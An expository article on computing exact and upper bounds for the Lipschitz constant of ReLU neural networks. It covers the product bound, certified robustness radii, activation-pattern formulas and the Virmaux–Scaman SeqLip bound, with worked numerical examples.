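# Exact and Tight Bounds on the Lipschitz Constant of a Neural Network, and What They Cost to Compute

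## What is the Lipschitz constant of a neural network, and why does a tight value matter?

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 10, any two inputs that lie 0.01 apart produce outputs at most 0.1 apart. Interest in the constants of neural networks goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier name the wrong object. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A proven upper bound on the constant limits how much an attacker can alter the network's output with an input change of a given size.

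*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews several other uses of the constant. It appears in bounds on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. It is also used in Wasserstein GANs (generative models whose training relies on a second network with a limited constant) and in invertible residual networks, which can recover an input from its output. In control engineering, a limit on a network's gain can help show that a feedback loop containing the network is stable.

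### Networks, and the constant over all inputs or some of them

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the vector x that reaches it by a matrix of weights M_k and adds a vector of biases b_k, which gives M_k x + b_k. Mathematicians call such a map affine. Between one affine layer and the next stands an activation function, which usually acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With K affine layers, and ρ for the activation function, the whole network is

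f(x) = M_K ρ( … ρ(M_2 ρ(M_1 x + b_1) + b_2) … ) + b_K.

Convolutional layers fit this description too, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights recur throughout the matrix.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

where ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The word "smallest" matters here. Any larger number satisfies the inequality as well, and is an upper bound on the constant.

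The Lipschitz constant L can be worked out by hand for a small network with two inputs, two outputs and no biases. M_1 multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, while M_2 leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. With a ReLU between them, f(x_1, x_2) = (10·ReLU(x_1), 10·ReLU(x_2)). Where both inputs are positive, the network multiplies every distance by exactly 10, and it never multiplies a distance by more, so L = 10. Where both inputs are negative, the output is always zero.

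The global Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs. Because of that difference between regions, it also helps to define a local Lipschitz constant, which is the same quantity with both inputs confined to a given region, such as a small ball around one photograph. In the small network, it is 0 on the region where both inputs are negative. A local constant cannot exceed the global one, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes global bounds as typically too loose to be informative and local constants as tighter but intractable to compute exactly. For some networks, only the local constant is finite. Standard attention layers, the core of the transformer models behind today's chatbots, have no finite global constant because how much they can stretch a change grows with the size of the input.

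### Spectral norm, singular values and the Jacobian

For a single affine layer, the biases cancel, since (Mx + b) − (My + b) = M(x − y). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the most that M can stretch any vector, which is the spectral norm ‖M‖.

The matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the circle of vectors of length 1 to an ellipse. It stretches (1, 1)/√2 the most, sending it to (3, 9)/√2, which has length √45 ≈ 6.71. It stretches the perpendicular vector (−1, 1)/√2 the least, sending it to (−3, 1)/√2, which has length √5 ≈ 2.24. These two lengths are the singular values of M, and the larger one is its spectral norm. We can compute them by taking the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which are 45 and 5.

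The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses the same facts as a product, M = U Σ Vᵀ. For this matrix, Vᵀ rotates by 45° clockwise, Σ stretches the horizontal axis by 6.71 and the vertical axis by 2.24, and U rotates by about 72° anticlockwise. Every matrix has an SVD, though for some matrices it includes a reflection as well as the rotations.

The constant also depends on how we measure the length of a vector. If length is the largest absolute entry, the constant of M is 9, its largest row sum of absolute values. If length is the sum of the absolute entries, the constant is 7, the largest column sum of absolute values. *Parseval Networks* (2017) derives layer constants for this wider family of norms, but most of the literature on tight bounds uses the Euclidean norm.

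A whole network is not a single matrix, but close to almost any input it behaves like one. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at the point x, and a tiny step v away from x changes the output by approximately J(x)v. In the small network the Jacobian at (1, 1) multiplies both coordinates by 10. At (1, −1) it multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0. ReLU has a corner at zero, where the derivative does not exist, but a classical theorem of Rademacher guarantees that such gaps take up no volume. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, accordingly start from the formula

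L = the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x,

the supremum being the maximum, or the value approached if no input attains it. The reasoning runs in two directions. On a straight walk from one input to another, no small step gets stretched by more than the largest Jacobian norm, so the whole walk does not either. And at a point where the Jacobian norm is close to its largest value, a tiny step in the most-stretched direction achieves almost that factor. For a ReLU network the Jacobian depends only on which neurons are on, which turns the formula into a search over on-off patterns.

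### The product bound

Another method takes much less computation and relies on one property of matrix norms, called submultiplicativity. For any two matrices that can be multiplied, ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. This follows from applying the definition of the norm twice, for any vector v: ‖A(Bv)‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖Bv‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ‖v‖.

The same argument works through a network one layer at a time. Two inputs at distance d leave the first affine layer at most ‖M_1‖ · d apart. ReLU cannot push two numbers further apart, so its own constant is 1 and the distance after it is no larger. The second affine layer multiplies the distance by at most ‖M_2‖, and so on to the end, which gives

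L ≤ ‖M_K‖ · … · ‖M_2‖ · ‖M_1‖.

This bound, called the product bound, was introduced by Szegedy and colleagues in the same 2013 paper, and Scaman and Virmaux credit them with the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. If the network uses activation functions other than ReLU, their Lipschitz constants are also multiplied in. According to Luo and colleagues, these are 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

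The product bound needs only one spectral norm per layer, but multiplying the norms can produce a very large number even when each layer contributes a modest factor. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues reported layer norms that multiply to about 790,000 with the normalisation layers left out, an average factor of only five or six per layer. Scaman and Virmaux got 36 million for a differently trained copy.

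Bounds this large are probably far above the true constant. The product bound is exact only if the input direction that each layer stretches most, after passing through that layer and the activation function, points along the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the small network above, M_1 stretches the horizontal direction and M_2 the vertical one. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but the true constant is 10. These errors multiply with depth, so if the mismatch at each of the nine joins in a ten-layer network inflates the bound by a factor of 2, the bound is 512 times too large.

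### The certified radius

The cost of that excess is easiest to see in a classifier. The network produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If an input moves by a distance d, the vector of scores moves by at most L · d. The worst way to spend that movement is to lower the top score and raise a rival's by equal amounts, L · d/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2 · L · d. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

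d < margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this result and use it to certify networks. The right-hand side is the certified radius: no perturbation shorter than it, of any kind, can flip the decision. (It guarantees that the decision is stable, not that it is correct.)

With a margin of 2, the radius is about 0.14 when L = 10 and about 0.0014 when L = 1,000. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.14 covers a change of 36 grey levels out of 255 in a single pixel. A radius of 0.0014 is smaller than one grey level in one pixel, so it covers no change that an ordinary image file could store.

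A large margin alone does not protect a network against small changes to its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one small photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, a drop that steep means the network's constant is at least about 100. A second network, built to have a constant of 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

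### Why the bound has to come from above

The true L is rarely available, so certification has to use an estimate. The estimate must be an upper bound, because a value below L makes the computed radius too large and the guarantee may be false. An upper bound keeps the guarantee valid, but a loose one makes the radius smaller than it could be. As Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, a large upper bound does not rule out adversarial examples, but it does not show that they exist either.

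Lower bounds are far easier to get. The ratio of output distance to input distance for any two inputs is one, and so is the Jacobian norm at any single point. A method called CLEVER samples the norm at many points and uses the statistics of extreme values to allow for larger norms that the sample missed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, so that each input value gets rounded to one of 255 levels. The network works almost as before, but the staircase is flat nearly everywhere, so a sampled gradient is almost surely zero. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp keeps the function Lipschitz. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, their slope is a million, yet 1,000 random samples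 of a single input value will miss every ramp 99.9% of the time. The sampled estimate is then zero for a function with a very large constant. The example is contrived, but Goodfellow also notes that ordinary rounding error can flatten gradients in the same way, with no warning to the user.

Computing the product bound carries the same danger. Software usually finds a spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by M and Mᵀ until the vector settles on the direction M stretches most. The method approaches the norm from below, and Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early underestimates L and so inflates the radius.

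An upper and a lower bound together give a range that contains the true Lipschitz constant, but that range can be very wide. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, Scaman and Virmaux computed a product upper bound of 4.5 million and a lower bound of 108, the largest Jacobian norm their search found. With a margin of 2, the certified radius is 0.0000003 if the true constant is 4.5 million and 0.013 if it is 108.

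### How much a tighter value is worth

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how far certified radii fall short of the distances at which attacks succeed, and why. For a small image classifier trained in the usual way, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median attack distance was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They computed the certified radius with a refined formula that treats the last layer separately, using an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant built up layer by layer. They split the gap into three factors. The upper bound was 39.9 times the global constant, the global constant was 1.13 times the local one, and the attack distance was 1.82 times the radius given by the local constant. The global and local constants were themselves estimated from the largest gradients found, so 39.9 may overstate the looseness of the bound. Even so, most of the gap came from the loose bound, and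 very little came from using a global constant instead of a local one. An exact global constant would have raised the typical certified radius from 0.012 to about 0.5 with no change to the network.

Training can also narrow the gap. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same architecture to keep its margins large relative to its own upper bound, the bound was only 1.42 times too large and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Later designs limit the constant of every layer to at most 1, so the product bound is also at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. Neither approach works for a network that is already trained and can't be changed. For such a network, a larger certificate from the same formula requires a tighter value of L.

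## How does the constant become a maximum over activation patterns?

The product bound treats each layer separately. An exact formula has to treat the layers jointly, which we can do by taking L = sup ‖J(x)‖ and writing the Jacobian J(x) as an explicit product of matrices.

### The Jacobian as a product of matrices

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a composition is the product of the Jacobians of its steps. An affine layer M_k z + b_k has the Jacobian M_k at every point. In an activation layer, a change in one neuron's input affects only that neuron's output, so the Jacobian is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry is the slope of the activation function at that neuron's current input. Scaman and Virmaux write g′_k for the list of slopes in activation layer k, and obtain

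L = sup over x of ‖M_K diag(g′_{K−1}) M_{K−1} … M_2 diag(g′_1) M_1‖.

The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the slopes depend on the input, and finding those of a late layer requires running the network up to that layer. The biases don't appear in the formula because the derivative of a constant is zero, but they help determine each neuron's slope by shifting its input.

A ReLU neuron passes a positive input on unchanged (slope 1) and replaces a negative input with 0 (slope 0). The activation pattern at x records which neurons are on (slope 1) and which are off (slope 0). These slopes are the diagonal entries of the diagonal matrices in J(x), so once we know the pattern, J(x) is a product of known matrices.

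A small network makes this concrete. It has one input, one output, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, no biases, and the weights

M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = diag(4, 1), M_3 = (1, −1).

The first layer copies x into two neurons. The second layer multiplies one copy by 4 and leaves the other unchanged, and the output layer subtracts the unchanged copy from the multiplied one. If x is above 0, all four neurons are on and the output is 4x − x = 3x. If x is below 0, both neurons in the first layer output 0, so the network outputs 0. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 3, while the product bound is √2 × 4 × √2 = 8.

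The pattern formula gives the same answer as the direct calculation. Let a_1 and a_2 be the slopes of the two neurons in the first hidden layer, and c_1 and c_2 those in the second. Multiplying out the matrices gives

J = 4·a_1·c_1 − a_2·c_2.

Two paths lead from the input to the output, one with weight 4 and one with weight −1. A path contributes to J only if both its neurons are on. For positive x, all four slopes are 1, so J = 3. For negative x, a_1 and a_2 are 0, so J = 0.

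### A maximum over a finite list

If we fix one activation pattern of a ReLU network, each neuron's input is an affine function of the network's input x, because an "on" neuron passes its input along and an "off" neuron outputs 0. Requiring a neuron to be on or off then imposes a single linear inequality on x. The inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy all these inequalities. They form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, on which the network is one affine map. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) starts from this division of the input space into polyhedra.

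A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so it has finitely many pieces. The Jacobian is constant on each piece. The supremum over infinitely many inputs therefore becomes a maximum over a finite list:

L = max over realisable patterns of ‖M_K D_{K−1} M_{K−1} … D_1 M_1‖,

where each D_k is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, and a pattern is realisable if some input produces it. The list leaves out patterns that occur only on a set with no volume, such as a single point, because the chain rule can give wrong slopes there. For smooth activation functions such as tanh the slopes vary continuously, so no finite list exists, and the formula stays a supremum over x.

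The same list gives local constants. If we confine the inputs to a convex region, only the patterns that occur inside the region count.

Without biases, multiplying x by a positive number multiplies every neuron's input by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off, and each piece is a cone with its tip at the origin. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) use this in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* to restrict the search to inputs of length 1. The small network has two cones, the positive and the negative half-line. Its four neurons have 16 conceivable patterns, but inputs produce only two, all on and all off (counting a neuron whose input is exactly zero as off).

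It is easy to test whether one pattern is realisable by checking whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, but testing every pattern is hard because even 100 neurons allow about 10³⁰ of them.

### Free patterns and the formal constant

Much of the difficulty comes from the link between the slopes and x. Scaman and Virmaux drop that link. They let every slope take any value between 0 and 1, independently of all the others, which gives

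L ≤ max over σ_1, …, σ_{K−1} of ‖M_K diag(σ_{K−1}) M_{K−1} … M_2 diag(σ_1) M_1‖,

where σ_k lists the freely chosen slopes of activation layer k. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call the right-hand side the formal global Lipschitz constant, and point out that most research on global constants studies this value instead of the true one. SeqLip, the bound of Scaman and Virmaux, also starts from it.

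The formal constant is never below the true constant, because the slopes that real inputs produce are among those allowed. It is never above the product bound either, because a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen a vector. In the small network it falls between the two. The 16 on-off patterns give four different values of J:

| Paths with both neurons on | Value of J | Number of patterns | Produced by some input? |
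|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Only the path with weight 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Only the path with weight −1 | −1 | 3 | No |
| Neither | 0 | 9 | One of the nine |

The formal constant is 4, compared with a true constant of 3 and a product bound of 8. The value 4 requires an activation pattern that keeps the first path open and the second closed. No network input produces such a pattern, because the two neurons in each layer always receive values of the same sign.

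The table lists only slopes of 0 or 1. The definition also allows values in between, but they never raise the maximum. If we hold every slope fixed except one, t, the product has the form A + tB, where A and B don't depend on t, because t appears in it only once. By the triangle inequality, ‖A + tB‖ is a convex function of t. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so either t = 0 or t = 1 gives a norm at least as large as any value in between. We can therefore move all the fractional slopes to 0 or 1, one at a time, without lowering the norm.

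For example, if a_1 = c_1 = 1 and a_2 = c_2 = ½ in the small network, then J = 4 − ¼ = 3.75. Raising a_2 to 1 gives 3.5, and lowering it to 0 gives 4, which is the maximum.

Wang and colleagues, like Scaman and Virmaux, make this replacement for networks with two affine layers, but the one-slope-at-a-time argument works at any depth and for other activation functions. If the slopes lie between α and β, the maximum occurs with every slope equal to α or β.

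The argument shows where the maximum lies but gives no reliable way to find it. Suppose a search starts with the path of weight 4 closed at both neurons and the other path open, so that |J| = 1. Turning on one neuron of the closed path leaves |J| at 1, because the other neuron still blocks the path. Turning off a neuron of the open path lowers |J| to 0. A search that changes one slope at a time would stop at 1, although the maximum is 4.

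### When no input produces the worst pattern

The formal constant is exact for some networks, including the one Scaman and Virmaux use to prove that the problem is hard. Their network has two affine layers, and the rows of M_1 are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as hidden neurons. The equation M_1 x + b_1 = z then has a solution for every z, so the hidden neurons can take any combination of signs, and every pattern is realisable.

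This freedom disappears when a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, as in the small network, where one input feeds two neurons. It can also disappear in deeper layers, which receive only what earlier ReLUs let through. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme example:

f(x) = ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outer one never receives a positive number, and f(x) = 0 for every x. The true constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is 1000 × 1000, or one million. The formal constant is also one million, because it is a maximum over all activation patterns, including the one with both neurons on, which no input produces.

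A neuron is dead if no input can switch it on. This one is easy to spot, but Kuang and colleagues describe a harder case. Two ReLUs in a row can form a unit whose output changes only while an earlier neuron's value is within a certain window. If that output then gets a weight of a million, the constant may be enormous or zero, depending on whether any input brings the earlier neuron's value into the window. An exact method therefore has to work out which values each neuron can reach.

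### The effect of biases

The formal constant depends only on the weights, while the true constant also depends on the biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that the biases alone can make an extreme difference. Their network has one input, one output and a hidden layer of d neurons, where d is even. All input weights are 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b_1) + ReLU(x + b_2) − … + ReLU(x + b_d).

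Each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √d, so the product bound is d for any choice of biases. If all biases are 1, each neuron cancels its neighbour and f is zero everywhere, so L = 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the neurons with negative output weights switch on at x = −1 and the others at x = 1. Between those two points the slope is −d/2, so L = d/2. With 100 neurons, the same weights give a constant of 0 or 50, depending on the biases. The formal constant is 50 in both cases, because a free pattern can switch on only the neurons whose output weights share a sign. A similar construction works for tanh.

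The formal constant is therefore the largest true constant that any choice of biases could give. To reach it, we take the free pattern with the largest norm and choose the biases layer by layer so that, at x = 0, each neuron's input is 1 if the pattern has the neuron on and −1 if the pattern has it off. The neurons' inputs change continuously with x, so the same pattern holds in a small ball around 0, where the Jacobian norm equals the formal constant.

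A method that uses only the weights therefore cannot guarantee an upper bound below the formal constant. It gives the same answer for all biases, so a lower answer would be wrong for some network with those weights. Kuang and colleagues make the same point about semidefinite-programming methods, which in effect assume the worst biases. Tighter bounds need information about the biases, as Wang and colleagues also note.

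In the small network, changing one bias is enough to raise the true constant from 3 to the worst case of 4. If the second neuron in the first layer has a bias of −1, the output becomes 4·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Its slope is 4 between 0 and 1, where only the first path is open, and 3 above 1.

Adding biases to a network cannot lower its constant. Dirksen and colleagues prove this by comparing a network f with f̃, the same network with all biases set to zero. Far from the origin, the biases are tiny relative to the signal, so f(rx)/r approaches f̃(x) as r grows. The stretching factor of f between rx and ry therefore approaches that of f̃ between x and y, so the constant of f is at least as large as that of f̃. For given weights, the true constant thus lies between the bias-free constant and the formal one, here between 3 and 4.

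Biases may have a much smaller effect in ordinary networks than in the d-neuron example. Dirksen and colleagues study networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. With n inputs, H hidden layers, no biases and enough neurons per layer, the Lipschitz constant is of the order of √(n · ln(eH)) with high probability, where e ≈ 2.718. With random biases, drawn from a normal distribution for example, their upper bound is of the order of √n · (√H + √ln N), where N is the number of neurons per layer. Biases could therefore raise the constant by a factor of roughly the square root of the depth, but not by a factor close to the width. These results do not cover trained networks, and training could change the effect of biases.

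### Kinks in the ReLU

The derivation used the chain rule, which assumes that every step has a derivative at its input. ReLU has no derivative at zero. In the small network, both neurons in the second layer receive exactly zero for every negative x, so the ordinary chain rule does not apply at half of the inputs.

*Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (Berner, Elbrächter and colleagues, 2019) proves that the product formula is still correct for almost every x, meaning all x outside a set of zero volume, whatever slope we assign to ReLU at zero. This is because if a neuron's input stays at zero throughout a region, the input's derivative there is zero, so the assigned slope gets multiplied by zero. In the small network, negative inputs make a_1 and a_2 equal to 0, so c_1 and c_2 have no effect on J.

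The remaining exceptions can still mislead a computer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write the identity function as

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network computes the identity function, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, finds derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule step by step, and it takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. At x = 0 both ReLU terms therefore vanish from the derivative, and PyTorch returns 2. If it took the slope at zero to be 1, it would return 0. A slope of ½ would give the correct derivative for this network, but the identity can also be written as ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x)), which would need a slope of about 0.71. Berner and colleagues note that no single choice is correct for all networks.

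A random input will almost never be such a point, but a grid that includes 0 will contain one. An optimiser searching for the largest norm may also settle on a point where the software gives a wrong result. Dirksen and colleagues show that including these points can raise the maximum but never lower it. An upper bound therefore stays valid, but a supposed lower bound, such as the largest norm a search has found, may exceed the true constant.

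Jordan and Dimakis handle the problem with the generalised Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975. At a point x, it is the set of matrices containing every limit that the ordinary Jacobian approaches along sequences of inputs converging to x, and every weighted average of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval from 0 to 1. For the identity function, the set contains only 1, however we write the function.

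They prove that L equals the largest norm of any matrix in the generalised Jacobian, or the supremum of those norms if no matrix attains it. Including weighted averages doesn't change this value because the norm is convex, so an average's norm is never larger than the largest norm among the matrices averaged. Earlier versions of this result covered only smooth functions with a single output. Theirs covers any Lipschitz function, with any number of outputs and any norms on the inputs and outputs. They also state it for local constants on any open region, but their proof follows the straight line from one input to another, so the region has to be convex. For example, suppose a function is 0 below x = 0 and 1 above x = 1, and the region leaves out the interval from 0 to 1. The slope is zero throughout the region, but the Lipschitz constant is not, because the function takes two different values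 there.

Automatic differentiation does not compute the generalised Jacobian directly, so Jordan and Dimakis also ask when the two agree. Their condition, general position, concerns the set of inputs at which a given neuron receives exactly zero. The network is in general position if any k of these sets meet, if at all, only in pieces whose dimension is k less than the number of inputs. With two inputs, each set is typically a bent line. Two of these lines may cross at a point, but a third may not pass through it. With one input, each set consists of separate points, and no two neurons may share one. The identity network above breaks this rule because both of its neurons switch at x = 0.

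For a network in general position, the chain rule always gives a member of the generalised Jacobian, whichever slopes between 0 and 1 we assign at the kinks. If k neurons receive zero at some point, their zero sets divide the neighbourhood of that point into 2ᵏ regions, one for each on-off combination of the k neurons. Every assignment of zeros and ones is therefore the activation pattern of some nearby inputs, and fractional slopes give weighted averages of the Jacobians at those inputs.

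Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost all ReLU networks are in general position, in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights and biases. Changing a neuron's bias moves its zero set, and only special values of the bias make that set run through a place where others already meet. The result therefore depends on biases that can vary. In a network without biases, every neuron receives zero at the origin, so such a network is never in general position if it has more neurons than inputs.

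The small network is one of these exceptions. At x = 0, all four neurons receive zero, so a search that treats each neuron as either on or off can pick any of the 16 patterns and would return a constant of 4 instead of 3. For any bias-free network, such a search returns the formal constant if the search region includes the origin.

That answer is wrong for the small network but correct for one very close to it. Changing the bias of the second neuron in the first layer from 0 to −0.000001 changes no output by more than 0.000001, but it makes the slope 4 between x = 0 and x = 0.000001, so the true Lipschitz constant becomes 4.

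## How does the Virmaux–Scaman bound work, and how close does it come?

The formal constant is a maximum over the slopes of all activation layers at once, so every extra neuron anywhere in the network doubles the number of on-off patterns to check. In 2018 Scaman and Virmaux proposed an upper bound called SeqLip, which replaces this one large maximum with a smaller one for each activation layer. (Later papers often cite them as Virmaux and Scaman, hence the other name of the bound.)

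The same paper introduces AutoLip, which extends the product bound to any function that a program computes in steps. For each earlier result that a step uses, AutoLip multiplies the largest possible partial derivative with respect to that result by the bound already found for it. The sum of these products is the bound for the step. In a plain feedforward network, each step uses only the one before it, so AutoLip gives the product bound, and many papers use "AutoLip" to mean that bound. SeqLip covers only these sequential networks.

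### Splitting one maximum into several

Three affine layers are enough to show every step of the derivation. The formal constant is then the maximum of ‖M_3 diag(σ_2) M_2 diag(σ_1) M_1‖, where σ_i lists the free slopes of the activation layer that follows M_i. Each matrix has a singular value decomposition M_i = U_i Σ_i V_iᵀ. If we keep only the non-zero singular values, Σ_i is a square diagonal matrix even when M_i is not square. Substituting the decompositions gives

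‖U_3 Σ_3 V_3ᵀ diag(σ_2) U_2 Σ_2 V_2ᵀ diag(σ_1) U_1 Σ_1 V_1ᵀ‖.

The matrix U_3 acts last and turns the output without changing its length, so removing it leaves the norm unchanged. V_1ᵀ acts first. It only turns the input and discards any directions that M_1 maps to zero, so we can remove it too.

The inner matrix Σ_2 stands between two activation layers. Its diagonal entries are positive, so it has a square root √Σ_2, the diagonal matrix of their square roots. We give one root to each side and group the factors around the activation layers:

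‖(Σ_3 V_3ᵀ diag(σ_2) U_2 √Σ_2) · (√Σ_2 V_2ᵀ diag(σ_1) U_1 Σ_1)‖.

The steps so far are all equalities. The inequality comes from submultiplicativity: the norm of this product is at most the product of the two norms. The slopes σ_1 now appear only in the right-hand factor and σ_2 only in the left-hand one, so we can maximise each norm separately.

For K affine layers the same steps give K − 1 factors:

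SeqLip = the product, for i = 1 to K − 1, of max over σ_i of ‖Σ̃_{i+1} V_{i+1}ᵀ diag(σ_i) U_i Σ̃_i‖.

Here Σ̃_i is Σ_i itself for the first and last layers, which have an activation layer on only one side, and √Σ_i for all the others. (The published formula numbers some of the slopes inconsistently. A conference reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux had already queried the indices in the draft.)

SeqLip never exceeds the product bound. The matrices V_{i+1}ᵀ, diag(σ_i) and U_i cannot lengthen a vector, so each factor is at most the largest entry of Σ̃_{i+1} times the largest entry of Σ̃_i. When we multiply these limits together, the two roots of each inner layer recombine, and the result is the product of the spectral norms. Hence

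true constant ≤ formal constant ≤ SeqLip ≤ product bound.

### What the split loses

The small network from the previous section has M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = diag(4, 1) and M_3 = (1, −1). Its true constant is 3, its formal constant 4 and its product bound 8. M_2 is already diagonal, so U_2 and V_2 do nothing and √Σ_2 = diag(2, 1). With slopes a_1, a_2 in the first activation layer and c_1, c_2 in the second, the two factors are

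(2a_1, a_2)ᵀ and (2c_1, −c_2).

Multiplying the two factors gives the Jacobian, 4·a_1·c_1 − a_2·c_2. Each factor is longest when all its slopes are 1, when its length is √(4 + 1) = √5. SeqLip is therefore √5 · √5 = 5.

With every neuron on, the first factor sends an input of length 1 to the vector (2, 1), and the second factor responds most strongly to changes in the direction (2, −1). Because the directions differ, multiplying the two lengths gives the wrong answer. The actual Jacobian is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. If we replace M_3 with (1, 1), the directions coincide. The network then computes 5x for positive x, and SeqLip equals the true constant of 5, while the product bound is still 8.

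Splitting Σ_2 into two equal roots gives a valid bound, and so does any other split. Putting all of Σ_2 into the first factor, for example, gives √17 · √2 ≈ 5.83. For this network, the equal split gives the smallest bound. If the first factor has diagonal entries x and y, the second has 4/x and 1/y, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality √(x² + y²) · √(16/x² + 1/y²) is at least 4 + 1 = 5.

A network with two affine layers has only one activation layer, so there is nothing to split and SeqLip equals the formal constant. The two-input network from the start, with M_1 = diag(10, 1) and M_2 = diag(1, 10), is an example. Its product bound is 100, and SeqLip gives the true constant, 10.

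In deeper networks, the split also adds no looseness if every inner matrix has a single non-zero singular value. Each inner matrix then passes only one number between activation layers, and the absolute value of a product of numbers is the product of their absolute values. Changing M_2 in the small network to diag(4, 0) lowers SeqLip to 4, which is then the true constant. The looseness of the split therefore comes from the second and later singular values of the inner matrices.

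### How misaligned singular vectors lower the bound

The product bound assumes that the signal enters each layer in the direction which that layer stretches most. SeqLip checks how nearly an activation layer can bring this about. Let u_k be the output direction that M_k stretches most (its first left singular vector) and v_{k+1} the input direction that M_{k+1} stretches most (its first right singular vector). The activation layer between them can only multiply each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. The best alignment it can achieve is

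a_k = max over σ of |⟨σ·v_{k+1}, u_k⟩|,

where σ·v is entry-by-entry multiplication and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. It is 1 if the two vectors are the same, and 0 if no coordinate is non-zero in both.

Alignment of the leading directions matters only if the other directions are much weaker. Write r_k for the second singular value of M_k divided by the first. Theorem 3 of Scaman and Virmaux states that SeqLip is at most the product bound multiplied by

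√( (1 − r_k − r_{k+1})·a_k² + r_k + r_{k+1} + r_k·r_{k+1} )

for each activation layer k.

The proof treats one SeqLip factor at a time. With the slopes fixed, each entry of the factor's matrix links one singular direction of M_k to one of M_{k+1}. We divide the matrix into four blocks: the entry that links the two leading directions, the rest of its row, the rest of its column, and everything else. The squared norm of the matrix is at most the sum of the squared norms of these blocks. Measured relative to the largest possible squared norm, the first block contributes at most a_k². The rest of the row and the rest of the column each come from a vector of length at most 1 with its leading entry removed, weighted by the smaller singular values, so they contribute at most r_k(1 − a_k²) and r_{k+1}(1 − a_k²), respectively. The last block contributes at most r_k·r_{k+1}. Adding the four terms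 gives the expression under the root.

In the small network, M_1 and M_3 have only one singular value, so r_1 = r_3 = 0, and r_2 = 1/4. The leading direction of M_2 is the first axis, and those of M_1 and M_3 lie at 45° to it, so a_1² = a_2² = 1/2. Each activation layer contributes a factor of √(3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4) = √0.625, so the bound is 8 · 0.625 = 5, which equals SeqLip. The bound is looser for the two-input network, where the leading directions lie on different axes, so a_1 = 0, and both ratios are 0.1. There the bound is 100 · √0.21 ≈ 46, while SeqLip is 10.

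If the ratios are negligible, the expression reduces to a_k, so each activation layer multiplies the bound by its alignment. Scaman and Virmaux estimate a typical alignment by taking u and v to be independent random unit vectors with n coordinates. They prove in Lemma 2 that the alignment approaches 1/π ≈ 0.32 as n grows.

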